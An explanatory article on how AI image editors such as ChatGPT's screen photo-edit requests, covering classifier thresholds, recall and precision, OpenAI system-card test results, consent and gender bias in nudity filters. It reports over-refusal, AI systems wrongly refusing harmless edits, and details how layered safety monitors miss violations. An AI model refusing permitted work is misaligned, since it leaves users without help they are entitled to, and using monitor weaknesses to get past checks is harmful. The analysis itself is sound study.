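# Why AI image generators refuse ordinary photo edits, and how strictness differs between providers

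## How an image edit request is checked

AI image generators make pictures from written instructions, and the best-known ones, including those in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, also edit photographs at a user's request. Their providers run automatic safety checks, mainly to stop sexual images of children, fake nudes of real people, and violent or deceptive pictures. The checks also stop some harmless requests, so someone who asks to brighten a family photo may be told that the request breaks a content policy. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), up from the 3 billion reported two months earlier in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). At that volume, a mistake on one image in ten thousand would mean 400,000 mistakes a week.

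An edit request consists of a photo and an instruction. For example, a woman uploads a holiday photo of her family in front of a hotel car park and types "change the background to a beach". If a safety decision leaves her without the picture she asked for, that is a refusal, whichever part of the system made the decision.

The program that receives her request is a multimodal image generator, a model that works with both text and images. OpenAI built one into its GPT-4o chat model in March 2025, and according to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), it could transform images it was given. Outside developers use the newer models through a programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Image generation*, the guide to that interface, covers both making an image from text alone and modifying all or part of an existing image. In a conversation, the model can also choose whether to create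 a new image or edit an existing one.

The two routes pose different problems for the safety checks. When a user types "a family on a beach", the generator invents the family. An upload shows a real place and real people, in whatever they were wearing that day, and those people may not know that anyone is editing their picture. A conventional photo editor changes only the pixels that the user edits, but the generator produces a new picture that should match the old one everywhere except in the background. OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as "better at editing only what you've asked for", which a conventional editor does by default. So the woman's request for a beach is also, in effect, a request for a new and realistic picture of her relatives. The tool is more useful to her if it reproduces them accurately, but that accuracy would also make a forgery of them more convincing.

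### The four checks

OpenAI reports a model's tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes alongside the model. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from 8 September 2026, has the fullest account of how the company checks an edit. Images 2.6 followed on 4 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for it too.

The first of the four checks is the only one that can stop a request before the image system has done any work. A language model, working from special-purpose safety prompts, compares the request with OpenAI's policy and refuses it if it finds a violation. This check examines the text of the request, which is sometimes enough to reveal a violation. For example, "make my colleague look drunk at her desk" is suspect whatever photo comes with it. The beach request contains nothing that this check would flag.

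OpenAI next checks the uploaded image with image classifiers, models that score how likely a picture is to belong to a category such as sexual content. The classifiers are meant to keep violating pictures out of the generator, and they can detect problems that don't appear in the instruction. "Brighten this" is harmless, but the attached photo may be a sexual image of someone who never agreed to its use. This check can also stop the woman's edit because of something she never mentioned, such as a toddler in a nappy at the edge of the frame.

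The third check examines the image and the instruction together to find what OpenAI calls "potential malicious edits". An image and an instruction that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. "Put him in handcuffs" is fine for a photo of a toy policeman, but applied to a photo of a neighbour it produces a fake picture of an arrest. In principle, checking both together can also clear a request that seems harmful from the instruction alone. For example, "take off the shirt" is harmless if the photo shows a shirt on a washing line.

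The fourth check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The woman asked for a beach and didn't mention clothes, but the generator might put her family in swimwear because it has learned that people often wear it there. A check on the request can't catch this because the picture doesn't exist yet. The fourth check can therefore block an edit over a detail that was in neither the photo nor the instruction.

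In the more technical part of the card, OpenAI sorts these checks into two groups. "Upstream refusals" are the policy checks on the request, and "downstream blocking" covers the rest. For downstream blocking, OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, a multimodal model trained to judge images and requests against written policy. It checks all text and images that go into the generator and the picture that comes out, and if it finds a violation in either, the user gets no image. OpenAI also uses the model to apply a biological-safety policy to every input and output, because an image can contain instructions for making something dangerous.

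A reasoning model of this kind takes the written policy as input and works out whether a case falls under it. A company can therefore change the policy without collecting new examples labelled by people, which a conventional classifier needs to learn a category. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model of this type that it released for others to use. It noted that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples could still do better, and that reasoning took more time and computing power.

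Analyzing the image and instruction together seems to be the newest part of the process. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, lists checks on the request, the input image and the result, but no separate check on the request and image together. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since the April monitor already received both text and images. But OpenAI described that monitor as a model trained to reason about content policies, and in September it added "prompt intent" to the description. Other companies run their checks in a similar order. McDowell's *Moderation in Real Time* (2026) describes how the video company Runway scans a user's prompt and any uploaded image, generates the output if they pass, and then scans the output.

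A safety system can also alter a picture instead of blocking it. OpenAI trained the slower "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn violating requests into acceptable ones. On the same prompts, all written to provoke violations, the standard mode produced a violating image 22.0 percent of the time and the thinking mode 6.7 percent. A user with bad intentions gets a tamer picture than they wanted. If the model mistakes a harmless request for a violating one, the user also gets an altered image, with no error message, and may put the difference down to poor drawing.

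How often the system blocks a request depends heavily on its subject. OpenAI tested Sunburst, the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, on another set of prompts written to provoke violations. Of these, 77.0 percent ended in a safe picture, 21.9 percent in a block and 1.09 percent in a violating picture that the system failed to block. The system blocked 89.1 percent of the prompts for sexual content and 9.2 percent of those for political content. OpenAI does not explain the gap. One plausible reason is that political prompts more often have a harmless version that the generator can draw instead. None of these prompts was an ordinary edit, so the figures don't show whether the system would block the woman's beach edit.

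### Scores, thresholds and errors

OpenAI does not publish the scores that its image system computes, but it offers outside developers a free moderation tool whose output shows what a classifier produces. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains that the tool takes text or an image and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category. The *score* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

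That score is correct, because the frame does depict violence, but it doesn't settle whether the image should be blocked. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions. Someone therefore has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which a result leads to a refusal. The war film frame would pass with a threshold of 0.9 but not with one of 0.5. Choosing a good threshold is hard. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer who wanted to allow skulls and revealing clothing asked whether a sexual score of 50 percent meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. One reply urged OpenAI to publish the threshold behind its own flag.

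A *false positive* is a harmless request that a classifier wrongly flags, for example by marking a family beach photo as sexual content. The opposite mistake is to miss a violating request. *Recall* is the share of violating items that a check catches. The April card reports that OpenAI ran 3,112 hostile prompts through the standard mode of Images 2.0. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the resulting images broke the policy. The check on images caught 598 of the 685, a recall of 87.3 percent. The check on prompts caught 529, or 77.2 percent.

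The prompt check caught 60 violating images that the image check missed, and by subtraction, the image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed. Together they caught 658, which raises recall to 96.1 percent and leaves 27 missed by both. Having several layers helps because each catches some of what another misses. But a flag from any layer is enough to stop an edit, so false positives can add up too.

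*Precision* is the share of flagged items that violate the policy. If a check flags 100 edits and 60 of them are violations, its precision is 60 percent, and it has flagged the other 40 by mistake. A system can have high recall and still refuse many acceptable edits. The April figures are not enough to calculate precision, because OpenAI did not report how many of the remaining 2,427 images, which were acceptable, its checks would have flagged.

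The last term is the *base rate*, the share of all requests that break the rules. If 10 out of 10,000 edit requests break the rules, the base rate is 0.1 percent. In OpenAI's April test, 22 percent of the images broke the rules, but only because OpenAI wrote the prompts to produce violations, and the company warns that they do not reflect typical user requests. The rarer real violations are, the larger the share of flags that fall on harmless edits.

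### Three failures that look alike

When an edit request fails, the user usually learns very little about why. OpenAI recommends that developers keep the message to the end user generic. The cause may be a rule that worked as intended, a classifier mistake, or a fault unrelated to safety.

A broad rule forbids a whole class of requests, including harmless ones. Suppose a provider bans all edits to uploaded photos of politicians. A man who ran into his senator on holiday asks the system to brighten their selfie a little, and it refuses. The classifier recognised the senator correctly and the provider applied its rule correctly, so the man could get his edit only if the rule changed. A more accurate classifier would not help him, and might make a refusal more likely because it would recognise more senators.

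In a classifier error, the system refuses a request that the provider's own policy allows, which is called *over-refusal*. A likely case comes from a 2025 complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *Image Generation*. The poster wrote that the system would not remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photo if a girlfriend in the picture had bare shins, and that in ChatGPT a picture would sometimes begin to appear and then vanish partway through. That the shins caused the refusal is a guess, and someone replied that OpenAI keeps its moderation process secret and that the post was speculation. If the guess is right, the refusal was a false positive, because OpenAI defines sexual content for its moderation tool as material "meant to arouse sexual excitement", and shins in a snapshot clearly do not fit that definition.

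Technical failures are easy to mistake for censorship. In April 2026 a user of Microsoft's Azure, a cloud service that offers OpenAI's models, could edit images on a test page but not from a program. One model, gpt-image-1.5, returned a 404 error, the standard web code for an address that can't be found. An older model returned a message that the safety system had blocked the request. SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's help forum, replied that the two problems had different causes. The newer model did not yet support editing through the interface the program used, so any photo would have produced the 404.

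Developers can distinguish a safety refusal from a technical failure more easily than ordinary users can. When OpenAI's image API blocks a request for safety reasons, it returns the error code "moderation_blocked", while server faults, rate limits and exhausted quotas have separate codes. The safety error may also include the stage of the block (input or output) and a broad label such as "sexual" or "violence", but OpenAI does not share the internal scores. Developers therefore still cannot tell from the code whether a rule forbade the edit or a classifier made a mistake.

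## Why safety filters catch harmless requests

A classifier's scores for harmless and violating images overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. For example, a snapshot of a family in swimwear and a badly lit sexual image may both score 0.4 for sexual content, since both show a lot of skin. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through, so a provider that lowers it to 0.3 to block the sexual image also blocks the family snapshot.

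Lowering the threshold therefore raises both recall and the number of false positives. According to Google's machine learning course, raising it tends to produce fewer false positives and more misses. A better classifier can reduce both types of error because it separates the two groups of scores more widely, but moving the threshold of a given classifier reduces one type and increases the other.

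Some text moderation systems are lenient and miss much of the harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with four models built for moderation. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 32.9 percent of harmless items on average. All four specialised models wrongly flagged a smaller share, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5 and 50.2 percent of the harmful items. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found a similar pattern on the social network Bluesky, where 83.7 percent of flagged posts were harmful but the service flagged only 22.2 percent of all harmful posts. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of harmless and harmful prompts, found that image generators also face this trade-off between refusing harmless requests and accepting harmful ones.

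### Where to put the threshold

There is a standard rule for choosing a threshold, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that an edit request has probability *p* of violating the policy, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing it does harm only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Allowing it does harm only if it violates the policy, so the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. Refusing is the cheaper choice once *p* reaches this value:

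threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If missing a violation is as bad as refusing a harmless edit, the threshold is 0.5. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01, and the provider should refuse any edit with at least a 1 percent chance of being a violation. Of the edits exactly at that threshold, 99 in 100 are harmless, but a provider that accepts the ratio will refuse them all, as the rule requires. The formula doesn't determine whether 99 is a fair ratio, which is a moral question.

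Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve credit card payments. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 in goodwill by refusing an honest one, earns 2 percent on each honest payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. It should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is about 4 percent or more, but a $10 payment only at about 40 percent. An honest customer making the larger payment is far more likely to have it refused than an equally honest customer making the smaller one. By the same logic, an image provider should set a lower threshold for refusing sexual images of real people than for refusing cartoon violence, so harmless requests that resemble the worst violations are the most likely to be refused.

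The rule also gives a reason to be strict when a model is new and its risks are uncertain. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company often launches models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. An edit refused in the first weeks may therefore pass later with the same photo and instruction.

### When violations are rare

Elkan's rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's score may be far from one. Developers train conventional classifiers on curated examples of safe and unsafe content, which can contain a much larger share of violations than real traffic does. Suppose half of the training images were violations. A score of 0.9 would then mean odds of 9 to 1 that an image violates the policy. If only one request in 1,000 is a violation in real use, the odds shrink by a factor of 999, to 9 to 999, and the same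 score corresponds to a probability of about 0.9 percent.

That calculation follows from a theorem in the same paper. It assumes that only the proportion of violations differs between training and use, not how violating or harmless images look. A provider can correct its scores for this difference if it has a good estimate of the base rate, which may change when a new kind of misuse becomes popular.

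Even with a well-chosen threshold, most refused requests can be harmless. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 of a million edit requests would violate the policy and 999,000 would not. The table uses invented but plausible error rates for one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless edits refused | Harmless share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
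| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 4,995 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 970 | 30 | 29,970 | 97% |

At the middle threshold, the classifier allows 99.5 percent of harmless edits, but 85 percent of its refusals are still mistakes. Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that the 0.5 percent it wrongly refuses outnumber the 90 percent of harmful requests it catches.

Each further step towards strictness also blocks more harmless edits for every violation it stops. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops another 200 violations and blocks about 22 harmless edits for each one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 stops another 70 and blocks about 357 harmless edits for each one. By Elkan's reasoning, the second step makes sense only for a provider that considers a missed violation more than about 357 times as bad as a blocked harmless edit.

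Real moderation data show the same pattern. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in 2022, and estimated that 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful. They found no classifier threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. The best classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2 percent of scores, but because hateful tweets are so rare, only about one tweet in 20 in that group would be hateful.

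Many of the false positives closely resembled real violations. Among tweets with the top 0.5 percent of scores, 38 percent were merely offensive, meaning they contained swearing or aggression but attacked no protected group. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech without endorsing it. In photo editing, the equivalents would be swimwear, breastfeeding and medical pictures, which share visible features with sexual images.

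Tonneau and colleagues recommend using classifiers to choose which tweets human moderators look at first, and letting the moderators decide what to do. This works less well for an image generator, because someone who asks for an edit is waiting for the picture, whereas a social network can remove a post an hour after it appears. Sending every doubtful family photo to a human reviewer would also intrude on the family's privacy.

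### How several checks add up

How fast false positives accumulate depends on how far the checks make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, and check number *i* wrongly flags a share *f*ᵢ of harmless requests, the share that at least one of them flags is:

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ)

Four checks that each flag 1 percent of harmless edits would together refuse 3.9 percent of them. A person who edits 20 unrelated photos would have a 55 percent chance of at least one refusal. The same formula gives recall if *f* is replaced with the share of violations that each check catches.

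In OpenAI's April 2026 test of Images 2.0, violating pictures that were hard for one check to catch were somewhat harder for the other as well. The prompt check caught 78 percent of the violating pictures that the image check also caught, but only 69 percent of those that the image check missed. Together, the two checks caught 96.1 percent of violating pictures, slightly less than the 97.1 percent they would have caught if they had missed pictures independently.

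Such correlation is normal, partly because some cases are hard for any method and partly because one company usually writes the policy for all the checks. The company may also build them from related models and train them on similar examples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time.

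*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect by having nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli estimates how many independent votes the models are equivalent to as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

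By the same formula, the two checks on Images 2.0 were equivalent to about 1.9 independent checks, since the correlation between their misses was only about 0.08. The correlation was probably low because one check examines the request and the other examines the picture, whereas Kohli's models all read the same sentences. In the model's thinking mode, the checks were even closer to independent, with a combined recall of 87.5 percent compared with the 88.0 percent expected from fully independent checks.

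False positives also add up less when the checks' mistakes are correlated. Four checks that each wrongly refuse 1 percent of harmless edits would together refuse 4 percent if their mistakes never overlapped, but only 1 percent if their mistakes were always the same. Mistakes probably overlap more for edits than for text prompts, because a good editor keeps most of the photo. A bare shoulder that wrongly triggers the check on the upload is still there when the last check examines the result. OpenAI's data can't show how much false positives overlap, because they cover only violating pictures, and checks that rarely miss the same violations may still wrongly flag the same harmless photos.

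Providers can also reduce false positives by running checks in sequence. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier with high recall to pick out content on the subject, then has a reasoning model review it. The classifier can't block anything by itself. If it wrongly picks out 5 percent of harmless content and the reasoning model wrongly confirms a tenth of that, only 0.5 percent is refused. However, this arrangement lowers recall, because a violation gets through if either model misses it. It also requires more computing power. In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of the total.

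### What OpenAI measured in 2025

When OpenAI launched 4o image generation in March 2025, it published figures for both kinds of error. The company has replaced that system several times since, but the figures are still an unusually clear record of the drawbacks of adding a check. The "not_unsafe" score measures how well the system avoids producing output that violates policy, and the "not_overrefuse" score measures how well it avoids refusing requests that the policy allows. A perfect system would score 1 on both.

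OpenAI first ran the tests with only the blocks on prompts and finished pictures. It then added refusals by the chat model, which can decline a request before the image generator starts. The tests used three sets of requests: one written by red teamers whom OpenAI had asked to attack the system, one generated by a program, and one made up of text prompts meant to reflect real use.

| Test set | Not_unsafe, blocks only | Not_unsafe, with chat refusals | Not_overrefuse, blocks only | Not_overrefuse, with chat refusals |
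|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world text prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human red-team set, the chat model cut unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 percent but raised over-refusal from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. Over-refusal rose most for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where the not_overrefuse score fell from 0.917 to 0.795. On the real-world prompts, over-refusal rose only from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

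The refusal rates for the two sets differ so much because the sets contain different harmless requests. People trying to provoke violations write prompts close to the limits of the policy, so even their permitted prompts look suspicious, such as a request for a wounded soldier on a film poster. Ordinary users ask for birthday cards and logos, which hardly any check would flag. If the system refused 14.4 percent of borderline requests and no others, a set in which about 5 percent of the permitted requests were borderline would produce the 0.7 percent that OpenAI measured. So 14.4 percent is the better guide for someone whose request is near the limit, and 0.7 percent for the average user.

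A rate of 0.7 percent means 7,000 wrongful refusals per million permitted requests, 3,000 of them by the chat model. At the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI now reports, the same rate would mean roughly 28 million wrongful refusals a week. That figure only indicates scale, because the rate comes from a system that is no longer OpenAI's main image model and the weekly total is for images, not requests.

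OpenAI chose the prompts behind the real-world figure from across its safety categories and did not say how many it used, so they may not be a fair sample of everyday use. The safety score was lower than on the red-team sets, which is another sign that the sample may be unrepresentative, though OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. If the set contained more risky prompts than normal traffic, 0.7 percent would overstate over-refusal for text prompts.

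The second weakness, which matters more for photo editing, is that the set contained no uploaded photos and therefore no edit requests. With an upload, the system can misjudge the photo as well as the prompt, and the photo often shows a real person. The true rate for edits could easily have been higher than 0.7 percent. Some of the automated red-team conversations did include uploads, but OpenAI did not report their results separately. The score also covers only requests that the policy allows, so it leaves out refusals under a broad rule.

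### The 2026 figures

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) reports how often a video generator's safety checks blocked unsafe videos and how often they let harmless ones through, for six categories of adversarial prompts. The checks were strictest on self-harm, where they blocked 99.7 percent of unsafe videos and let 94.6 percent of harmless ones through. For extremism and hate, they blocked 96.8 percent of unsafe videos and let 99.1 percent of harmless ones through.

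The card for Images 2.0, from April 2026, covers only the first kind of error. It also shows that recall alone can mislead. The checks together caught 87.5 percent of violating pictures in thinking mode and 96.1 percent in standard mode. But because thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures, the share of all pictures that broke the policy and got past the checks was almost the same, at 0.8 percent in thinking mode and 0.9 percent in standard mode.

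In September, OpenAI switched to reporting the outcome of each hostile prompt for Images 2.5. It tested both new models, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

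Both new models blocked fewer prompts than Images 2.0 and produced more safe pictures, and these differences are statistically significant. The last column shows no statistically significant difference in how many violations got through. These results are encouraging for people with harmless requests, but all the prompts tested were hostile.

OpenAI labels higher shares of both blocked prompts and safe pictures as better. But these two shares and the share of violating pictures add up to 100 percent, so if the violating share stays the same, one of the other two can rise only when the other falls. OpenAI's definition also counts any block on a hostile prompt as a success, which can hide an error, because the generator might have answered that prompt with a harmless picture. When a check stops a request before the generator starts, there is no picture to judge.

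Neither 2026 card reports an over-refusal rate. The closest they come is OpenAI's statement that its monitor for biological risks has recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems, which it makes without giving numbers. Recall alone doesn't show how often a system refuses harmless requests, since one that refused every request would have a recall of 100 percent. Outsiders can only estimate the over-refusal rate by sending harmless requests themselves and counting the refusals.

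## Photos of real adults: consent, fame and clothing

To apply a provider's rules to a photo of an adult, a safety system has to work out whether the person is real, whether they are famous and whether they agreed to the edit. It has only the picture and a sentence or two of instructions, which contain little evidence of consent.

### Real or invented, private or famous

Editing systems seem to treat realistic AI images of invented people like photos of real people, which they closely resemble. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested editing models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba on 660 images, half of them AI-generated and half human-made. It paired each image with nine instructions: three neutral ones (such as adjusting the brightness), three requests to hide sensitive details, and three with harmful intent. For Google's and OpenAI's models, the share of edits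 allowed differed by less than 2 percentage points between AI-generated and human-made images.

Treating every realistic face as real protects people whose photos look artificial, but it also means that a novelist editing a picture of an invented heroine is subject to the same checks as someone editing a photo of a neighbour. OpenAI embeds an invisible watermark in pictures from its image tools, but it can't use the watermark to tell invented people from real ones, because an edited photo of a real family on an artificial beach would carry it too.

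Fame is easier to detect, because a system can compare an uploaded face with photos of known people. However, false matches become more likely as the list of known people grows. Suppose a system compares each face with 10,000 public figures, and each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching an ordinary person. If the errors are independent, nearly 10 percent of ordinary people would match somebody famous. Private people aren't on such lists, and a provider could recognise them only by building a database of everyone's faces, which would invade their privacy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid customers to use its services for "facial recognition databases without data subject consent".

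A system that recognises a politician still needs a rule about politicians, and companies' written rules are a poor guide to what their products do. Yang and colleagues compared company policies and found that OpenAI's covered political content and Google's did not. Yet OpenAI's model allowed 70.4 percent of edits to political images that the benchmark labels unsafe, while Google's allowed 34.8 percent. The category also includes ballot boxes and protests, so these figures don't measure how either company treats famous faces.

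### Consent and its substitutes

Suppose two men upload the same photo of a woman in a winter coat and type "put her in a swimsuit". One runs a clothing shop with her and is making an advert that she has approved. The other is a former boyfriend. Their requests are identical, so a system that judges only the request must give both men the same answer, however good its classifier is. Even if the provider knew that 5 percent of such requests came without consent, and used that figure as the probability of a violation in Elkan's rule, it would still have to allow all of the requests or refuse all of them.

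Consent is also specific to a use. A bridesmaid who posed for a wedding photo may welcome an edit that improves the lighting but object to one that slims her waist. She can change her mind later, and the image file won't show that she has.

OpenAI's written rule still depends on consent. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, bars users from editing images or videos "that depict any real individual without their explicit consent". Taken literally, the rule forbids brightening a wedding photo unless every guest in it has explicitly agreed. It makes no exception for small edits, relatives or the dead. The policy is more permissive about public figures, whom ChatGPT can often draw from a text prompt unless they opt out. OpenAI's general usage policies are narrower and prohibit only certain uses of a person's likeness without consent.

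OpenAI's marketing encourages edits that its rule forbids. When the company launched Images 2.5 in September 2026, it advertised the model's ability to move "familiar subjects" into new settings and promoted a prompt that shows people how they would have looked in the 1980s. The system card for the same model warns of more convincing deepfakes of real people and describes a check for malicious edits, but no step that asks for consent. In practice, OpenAI trusts the user about consent and looks for signs of harm. This lets families edit their wedding photos, but it also allows unwelcome edits that look innocent, such as adding an ex-wife to a new family portrait.

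Over-refusal is also hard to define because OpenAI's written policy doesn't match how its product is used. Refusing to edit a wedding photo isn't over-refusal under the literal policy, which forbids the edit. But most users would call the refusal a mistake, and judging by its advertising, OpenAI would too.

A provider can also ask users to confirm that they have consent. In OpenAI's video app Sora, users could animate photos of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Confirming takes an honest user a few seconds, and the question may deter someone who hadn't thought about permission or who is afraid to lie on the record. A determined abuser will confirm anyway. OpenAI also applied especially strict limits to these videos.

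Sora also had a feature called characters, which came closer to real evidence of consent because permission came from the person depicted rather than the person making the video. It captured a person's face and voice, and that person decided who could use them, saw every resulting video, including other people's drafts, and could withdraw permission at any time. But the feature protected only people who had signed up, and most people in a family album had not. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026.

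The remaining option is to refuse a whole class of edits that people rarely agree to, such as undressing someone. The provider then doesn't need to know whether the person consented, but it refuses the shop owner as well as the former boyfriend and allows any unwelcome edit outside the class. All three companies whose policies Yang and colleagues compared prohibit sexual images. The content of the photo also affected the decision most in this category, probably because developers have worked on nudity classifiers for more than a decade.

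### How nudity filters work

Developers call these programs NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, describe three that work in different ways:

- NSFW-CNN gives each image a score in five categories: porn, sexy, hentai (sexual cartoons), neutral and drawings. It flags an image if the porn score is above 0.7.
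- CLIP-classifier first converts the image to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar images lie close together. A small network trained on about 242,000 examples then turns the embedding into a single score, again with a threshold of 0.7.
- CLIP-distance compares the image's embedding with those of 17 unpublished NSFW concepts and flags the image if it is too close to any of them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes this check and replaces a flagged picture with a black one.

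All three measure resemblance and contain no definition of nudity, so they also react to things that only look like sexual content or often appear alongside it. CLIP-distance flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. Swimwear, sport, breastfeeding and medical photos all show bare skin, and a fashion photo may have the pose and lighting of an erotic one. People judge such pictures innocent because they understand the situation, which a resemblance score mostly does not capture.

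Some companies also offer tools that score how "racy" or sexually suggestive an image is, and these can flag people who are fully clothed. Two journalists ran hundreds of photos through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon for a Guardian investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *'There Is No Standard'* (2023). One photo, from the US National Cancer Institute, showed how to examine a breast for lumps. Google's tool gave it the highest possible score for raciness, Microsoft's rated it explicitly sexual with 82 percent confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity. Microsoft's tool also rated a picture of a pregnant belly sexually suggestive with 90 percent confidence. Amazon replied that its service only labels what it detects and leaves human moderators to judge whether an image is appropriate.

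An older audit shows that a nudity score reveals little about consent. *Large image datasets* (2020) searched for misogynistic pictures in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos that developers use to train image classifiers, and used a nudity classifier to narrow the search. ImageNet's bikini category had an average nudity score of 0.859 out of 1, but the researchers had to look through the pictures themselves to work out which women had not agreed to be in them. They confirmed 24 voyeuristic beach pictures.

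A filter that checks both the upload and the finished edit may also be more accurate on the upload. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that several classifiers, including two trained on real photos, recognised unsafe real-world images better than unsafe AI-generated ones.

### Higher scores for women

Leu and colleagues tested the three classifiers on two collections of photos of people, one gathered from the web and the other showing everyday scenes. They treated all the photos as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. Annotators had recorded whether the people in each photo appeared to be women or men.

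| Classifier | Web photos, women | Web photos, men | Everyday scenes, women | Everyday scenes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The size of the bias depends a lot on the classifier. CLIP-classifier flagged women in the web photos 28 times as often as men, while CLIP-distance flagged women and men at almost the same rate in everyday scenes. At CLIP-classifier's error rates for everyday scenes, ten unrelated photos of women would have about a 41 percent chance of at least one false flag, compared with 8 percent for ten photos of men.

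Many of the flagged women were just playing sport, eating or posing for a camera, though part of the gap might come from the choice of photos, since web pictures of women may include more fashion shoots and bare shoulders. Leu and colleagues also covered parts of each image to see which parts changed the score. With CLIP-classifier, the area around the face usually mattered most. In one photo, the score depended mainly on a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. This suggests the classifier had learned to associate feminine faces with sexual content. The study didn't measure how much real sexual content each classifier missed, so it can't show which of the three is best overall.

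The Guardian's journalists found a similar effect with clothing. Microsoft's tool gave a raciness score of 96 percent to a photo of two women in underwear and 14 percent to a photo of two men in underwear. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself bare-chested in long trousers and scored below 22 percent. The score rose to 97 percent when he put on a bra and to 99 percent when someone held the bra next to him. Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women. A few photos can't settle that dispute, because they don't show the tool's error rate.

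The bias also appears in art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on paintings of nudes, and two of the classifiers wrongly flagged paintings of women significantly more often than paintings of men.

Newer research has not established whether the filters in today's image editors share this bias. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) warns that nudity detectors may flag women more often, but it cites the 2023 investigation as its evidence. OpenAI's safety reasoning model works from a written policy and might recognise a breast examination as medical, but the Images 2.5 system card gives no separate figures for men and women.

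Yang and colleagues didn't compare men and women either, but their results show how strongly sexual content affects a decision. OpenAI's model allowed 14.8 percent of all edits to unsafe sexual images. Even if all of those came from the six harmless instructions, it allowed at most 22 percent of harmless edits to these images, compared with about 79 percent for unsafe images of all kinds. It must therefore have refused many requests to brighten a sexual image or blur part of it. On the safe images in the sexual category, it allowed 60.4 percent of all edits, not far below the 66.7 percent it would have allowed by accepting every harmless instruction and refusing every harmful one.

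This good result for safe images may not hold more widely. The researchers deliberately chose safe images with the lowest scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, which probably excluded most swimwear and breastfeeding photos. They also tested older models, gpt-image-1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-image.

### Hijabs, dresses and the line at bare skin

On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published a small test of how chatbots handle requests to remove clothing. The newspaper asked them to take a hijab off an AI-generated woman, then tried other garments (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*).

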